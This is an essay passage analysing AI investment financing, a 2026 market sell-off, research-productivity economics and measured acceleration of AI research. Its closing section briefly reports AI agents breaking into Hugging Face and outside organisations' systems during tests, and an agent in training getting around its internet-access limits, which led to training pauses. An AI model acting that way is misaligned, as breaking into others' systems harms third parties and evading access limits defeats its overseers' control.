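For most of the boom, the four companies paid for data centres out of their profits. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a report on a Turkish investment site, compares their capital expenditure with the cash from their operations. In the first nine months of 2025, they had $144 billion left after capital expenditure. In the same months of 2026, they spent $497 billion of the $498 billion their operations brought in. Their capital expenditure had risen by 93% and their cash from operations by only 24%.

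Spending will probably be higher next year. NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026) cites a forecast of $935 billion for 2027 from the Indian broker JM Financial, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely. If the companies' operating cash grows by another 24%, it will reach about $820 billion. They would then need between $110 billion and $180 billion in outside funding, even if they paid nothing to shareholders.

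Large technology companies have already started raising money from investors. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish report on the European Central Bank's (ECB) financial stability review, says the largest cloud companies have issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the United States this year. The ECB also counts over $4 trillion of commitments that don't appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

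Much of the debt will outlast the chips it pays for. If a company borrows for ten years to buy chips that last six, it will keep making payments for four years after replacing them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB compares AI to those bubbles because AI companies have moved into debt so quickly, but does not call AI a bubble.

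Alphabet could withstand a long slump. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that the company held $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are much weaker financially. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 were yielding almost 18% in late November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. At that rate, every $1 billion of new borrowing would cost almost $180 million a year in interest.

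OpenAI is the most exposed of the large AI developers. In September 2026 the Financial Times put OpenAI's forecast losses at nearly $280 billion by 2030. Its third-quarter loss, before various adjustments, was about $11 billion, a rate of $44 billion a year. Five years at that rate would total $220 billion, so the forecast seems to be based on losses growing before they shrink.

Anthropic's finances look worse than they are. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge, mainly because its own value had risen. Its operating loss was $693 million. Its commitments to buy computing are a larger risk. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in such agreements over about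 ten years. That averages up to $81 billion a year, equal to Anthropic's revenue run rate in October, though some agreements are conditional and the total could be lower.

Suppliers have also been financing their own customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends it on the maker's chips. The maker reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular deals make it hard to judge real demand. JM Financial says Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would have to, probably while its chip sales were falling.

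### The sell-off of late 2026

In October, investors started to doubt the boom. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US share index, reached a record on 6 October and then fell. Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a single day after it reported its results. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) points out that the older businesses paying for AI were also slowing, partly because AI was taking their customers. Google's AI summaries, for example, reduce how many people click through from its search pages.

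On 3 November, American voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to JM Financial. Two days later, shares in companies that supply data centres fell steeply, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. The Nasdaq then dropped 10% in the week of Anthropic's share sale. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, attributes part of that drop to a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, but thinks one company's crisis cannot explain so wide a fall. By 25 November, Anthropic had traded 11% below its offer price, as CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports.

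JM Financial blames the sell-off on more expensive borrowing, political opposition to building, and doubts about how companies are financing the boom. It argues that weak earnings were not the cause, since Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year. It sees an early sign of trouble in OpenAI's November funding round, which was smaller and at a lower valuation than before.

Lower share prices make it more expensive for a company to raise new money, though they don't reduce the cash it already has. After a 13% fall, a company has to sell 15% more shares to raise the same amount. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026) describes how falling share prices could cause further falls. In this reversal of the commercial loop, companies that can't raise money would postpone data centres, chip makers would lose orders, and their shares would fall further.

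By early December, none of the four large buyers had cut its spending plans because of the sell-off. Alphabet and Amazon said in October that they would spend considerably more in 2027, and the first detailed plans are due in late January. But Oracle, another large cloud company, plans for its capital expenditure to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, when it hopes to stop relying on outside money, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

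Cheap AI could also end the boom. Realtid reports the ECB's warning that investors may not get the profits they expect if cheaper models challenge the leaders. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) describes how AI shares fell in July 2026, when Moonshot released its inexpensive Kimi K3. An equally good cheap model would take away the high prices that investors in frontier models are counting on, even though the old argument treats affordable AI as what attracts investment.

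The same review reports another sell-off in September, after Amodei called for slower AI development and other industry leaders agreed. If the developers slowed down together, for safety or because of regulation, much of the planned computing might have no buyer.

### What earlier crashes left behind

AI has already had one commercial crash. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems and often ran them on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for the programming language that AI researchers preferred. By 1987, ordinary workstations could run the same programs for much less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Many companies also found that their expert systems were costly to keep up to date and failed on cases their developers hadn't foreseen. The American military research agency cut its AI funding around the same time.

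Cheaper hardware helped end that boom by ruining the companies that sold expensive machines. Research continued, but with less money for ambitious projects, and many researchers stopped calling their work AI. Programs that learned from data improved through the 1990s on the cheap workstations and personal computers that Moravec described. The crash may even have helped general AI by freeing the graduates Solomonoff had seen leave to work on expert systems, though it's hard to know how many came back.

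The telecoms crash left more usable equipment behind. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for internet traffic that didn't arrive in time. Global Crossing, which had listed assets of about $22 billion, went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean investor later bought a majority stake for $250 million. The fibre still worked, and internet companies used it cheaply for years. But the crash hurt the laboratories that had developed the equipment. Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, cut most of its workforce.

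A crash in AI would probably leave less lasting value than the telecom crash did, because fibre lasts for decades and a server for perhaps six years. A two-year slump would use up a third of a server's life, though the buildings and power connections would last longer. But most of the fibre had never carried any traffic, whereas customers are using the AI chips. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst quoted by Investing News Network, cites this as a reason to think the AI boom is sounder.

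University researchers would gain from cheap second-hand computing. If H100 rents fell from $2.95 to $1 an hour, a $100,000 grant would rent eight chips for 17 months instead of six months. Frontier developers would gain much less. Even at half price, the 48,000-chip training run described earlier would cost more than $370 million, and somebody would have to risk that much just after a crash. Moravec's model of AI budgets suggests that moving from a few enormous projects to many small ones would delay the first AGI, if computing power per project determines how fast research advances.

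Croucher argues that AI can thrive even if the companies that financed it fail. Whether that holds at the frontier depends on which developers run out of money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before its share sale. It spent about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it could have operated for almost four years without any revenue. OpenAI, which was spending twice what it earned and still looking for new investors, would probably have to cut its research much sooner.

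## Does more money make AI research go faster?

Even if the spending continues despite the sell-off, research may not speed up in proportion, because teams duplicate each other's work and the easy improvements run out. Economists model this with an equation of the kind Hanson wanted from Moravec in 1998.

### The equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues use a version of it for AI. It gives the growth rate of technology, *g*, as

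*g* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology. For AI, economists usually take this to be algorithmic efficiency, so *A* doubles when better methods let a developer train an equally good model with half the compute. *R* is research inputs, meaning researchers, compute and data. δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.

λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ were 1, twice the inputs would bring twice the progress. If it is 0.6, they bring only 2^0.6, or 1.52 times as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this "stepping on toes": research teams that work in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts. β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate unless inputs rise.

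If λ is 0.6, β is 1, and research inputs grow by 20% a year, compounded continuously, technology settles into growth of 12% a year (0.6 × 20%), because at that rate the growing inputs exactly offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. Suppose a boom doubles the inputs once, and they then keep growing at 20%. Technology's growth rate jumps by 52%, to about 18% a year. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the rate falls back to 15% after five years and 13% after ten. Technology ends up 52% ahead of its old path, a lead of about three and a half years.

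If inputs grow by 60% a year instead of 20%, long-run growth rises from 12% to 36%, but only for as long as inputs keep growing at 60%. A single wave of investment therefore puts research ahead of where it would have been, but the pace stays higher only if spending keeps growing faster than before. No industry can keep that up for long. A research budget of $50 billion that tripled every year would exceed the output of the whole American economy within six years.

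### Moore's law needed more and more researchers

Computer chips are the best-known example of research getting harder. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that keeping up this pace had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s (*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, 2020). Research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's report on an earlier draft of the paper (*Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas*, 2017).

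Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". By its count, chips had gone through 25 doublings and become about 32 million times as dense, so nobody should be surprised that the next doubling needed more people. The objection is fair, because an 18-fold increase over 25 doublings is only about 12% more researchers for each doubling. But Moore's law would still have slowed if the industry had not hired those extra researchers.

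Moravec started his argument from falling hardware prices. But on this evidence, prices fell partly because computer sales paid for growing research budgets.

### What AI research gets for its money

Dividing the growth rate of *A* by the growth rate of *R* gives λ/β, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research, at least while progress is steady. They assume that research inputs in AI tripled each year, because staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. The calculated return then depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress one uses.

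| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly factor | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Early training stage, small models | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Early training stage, frontier models | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Early training stage, 2024 estimate | 3 | 1.0 |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10 | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use 1.0 in their own calculation. Inputs and results both grew very fast, so the table gives no reason to think that money stopped producing results. But it doesn't prove that the inputs caused the results, and the spread is too wide to predict what another $10 billion would achieve.

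The first two rows come from the same researchers, who found that new methods help large models more than small ones. Some of these methods may hardly help at all without a very large computer. If so, a developer that stopped buying compute would soon get less out of its researchers' ideas.

Most research compute goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of models it released, and the rest for work such as testing methods at smaller scale. The cost of a training run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the research behind it.

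If AI companies stopped raising their budgets, cheaper hardware alone would keep research progressing, but far more slowly than now. At constant wages, the companies couldn't hire more staff, but each dollar would buy more compute every year. If salaries take a third of the money, as Cottier and colleagues estimated, and compute takes the rest, with its price-performance still rising 49% a year, research inputs would grow by about 30% a year. With a return of 1.0, algorithmic efficiency would also grow by about 30% a year instead of tripling.

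This calculation assumes that compute can partly replace researchers, but nobody knows how well it can. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this in two ways. In their main model, compute and researchers are strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became strong complements, meaning that more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. If the second estimate is right, a laboratory that doubled its staff but not its chips would mostly have more researchers waiting for compute.

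### Did progress speed up?

The two most cited measures cover today's general-purpose models. Neither measures the distance to AGI, which may need ideas that don't raise scores on these tests.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. Few models have results on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together. It can compare two models that have no benchmark in common through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. One point is a small difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

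According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase in pace of about 90%. Since September 2024 it has risen steadily by 14 points a year. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed an acceleration, and for those a pair of straight lines predicted the left-out results best. Progress apparently sped up once and then continued at a steady pace.

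METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which an AI model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

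METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Its January 2026 update gave a much steeper trend, which *METR Time Horizons* puts at tenfold a year. But METR had also removed flawed tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, so the two trends don't come from quite the same test. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models reached that level in spring 2026, so the series can't show whether the pace has changed since then.

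### Money, method or measurement?

Money doesn't explain why the index changed pace when it did, in 2024. The cost of the largest training runs had already been growing 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and the big increases in revenue from customers came after the change. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026.

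The spending was still necessary. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher on the index. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would add about 10 points a year, and tripling algorithmic efficiency each year would add another 7. The total is slightly more than the index gained per year after 2024. Steady growth in inputs could therefore sustain the present pace, but it doesn't explain why progress was slower before 2024.

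Reasoning models are a better candidate. They work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers on many problems. Epoch AI finds that models without such reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. The dates don't match perfectly, because the index sped up in April and OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September, but Epoch AI dates the change in METR's series to October 2024.

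A new method also lets developers progress faster for a while on their existing budgets. If a developer uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning, it can double that share five times, to 32%, without buying more chips. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. The index showed no such slowdown up to September 2026.

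Part of the change may come from the tests. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a gain from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as a gain from 115 to 130. It also argues that the choice of benchmarks depends on the models that exist, and that this can affect results such as the 2024 acceleration. Benchmarks tend to use questions with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning, so scores could have risen faster than usefulness. Epoch AI warns that its figures from before 2023, which partly determine how slow the earlier pace looks, are very uncertain.

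A new method seems to have changed the pace of progress, and large budgets let developers exploit it quickly. The tests may have made the change look bigger than it was. Funding in 2023 could not have guaranteed reasoning models by a given date, but with less money the field would probably have taken longer to find out how well they worked.

### AI as a research input

Companies can now also spend research money on AI that does some of the research. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher used almost no AI in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day in late August. That is roughly $13,000 a month, fifteen times what the software company in He and colleagues' study spent per developer. In the equation, AI raises *R* much faster than recruiting people can.

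It is hard to say how much this raises *R*. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that output per researcher has therefore more than doubled, if each line is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is generous. In Demirer and colleagues' data, 17 times as many lines of code came with only 1.3 times as many releases.

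Direct tests of AI on research problems show more modest gains. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that each 1% gain had taken people about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 for each attempt, but their contributions were small. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks the apples within its reach. The robot saves people a lot of work on the lower branches, but a second robot of the same height adds little.

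In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

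| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's version of the capabilities index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The first two rows come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and the others from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The result depends considerably on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at the Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace. METR itself notes that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. In informal polls, employees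 said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these polls very little weight.

METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve this by scaling up training compute faster than before. It tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a logarithmic scale, as in the earlier breakdown of compute growth, 80% of a 1.9-fold increase is a factor of about 1.7. The central estimate of AI's contribution is therefore still short of a doubling, though the top of the range exceeds a doubling. METR's baseline was also a period in which AI already helped, whereas Anthropic's was research done without AI. Even so, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

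Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR attributes too much of that acceleration to AI. Laboratories use compute for experiments as well as training, and a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If Anthropic's AI-assisted labour and its experimental compute both doubled, progress would double too, but compute would account for 45% of the increase. If only labour increased, the company would need about 3.5 times as much to double progress. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. He infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so his figure is no firmer than METR's, but it would mean that much of the acceleration still depends on money.

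Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that the process could continue without more money only if each extra point on the capabilities index raised research effort by 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, compared with roughly none from the tools of early 2025. Spread over 16 points, that comes to 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham's group expects the percentage to rise as models improve. Forethought, a research group, says two obstacles would remain even then. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new model can take months. Forethought thinks more efficient methods could ease both.

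METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because its view changed several times during the study. One year of data from one company is also too little to tell whether research speed has made a lasting one-time increase or begun a continuing acceleration.

### What research loses to commerce

Customers use chips that researchers could otherwise use. In the first half of 2026, serving paying and free users took about a third of Anthropic's computing bill, and research and training took the rest. Each dollar of computing spent on users brought in more than five dollars in revenue. Normally a company can use that money to buy more chips for its researchers. But when nobody has chips to sell, as in much of 2026, every new customer competes with experiments for the same machines.

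Competition also encourages secrecy. Google published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor how much compute it had used. It also kept the method behind its first reasoning models secret. DeepSeek published its own method, with comparable results, about four months later, but in the meantime many teams had to repeat work that OpenAI had already done. This duplication lowers λ in the equation.

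Anthropic recently tried to slow other developers down by removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its study of the company. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the details were "commercially sensitive" and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

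Companies have also hired many of the people who would have taught and published at universities. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of 2024's notable models to industry. Researchers who move still do research, usually with far better equipment, so *R* may rise at first. The loss comes later, if fewer professors train fewer students or if nobody outside the companies can check their results.

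Salaries and equipment also draw researchers towards work that sells. Joel Klinger and colleagues found in 2020 that AI research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research, and had more influence. Solomonoff saw the same problem with expert systems in 1985, although the language models sold today are at least general-purpose. If bigger and better-trained language models lead to AGI, the concentration of effort will bring it sooner. If AGI needs something else, the equation can be misleading, because most of the growth in *R* would go into the wrong *A*.

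### Pauses that money could not prevent

In 2026 the two richest AI developers stopped some of their training for reasons unrelated to cost. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks, after its own models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests.

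OpenAI stopped again in September, when an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses probably delayed research only slightly. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and METR measured Anthropic's faster pace over a period that included the company's own pause. But both companies paused while taking in record revenue, and a larger budget would have let OpenAI restart sooner only if it had helped produce the safeguards. Pauses may get longer for more capable models if the safeguards get harder to build.

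Money doesn't always get a data centre built, either. Developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, according to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Over three years, the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion, about an eighth of what the four largest buyers planned to spend in 2026.
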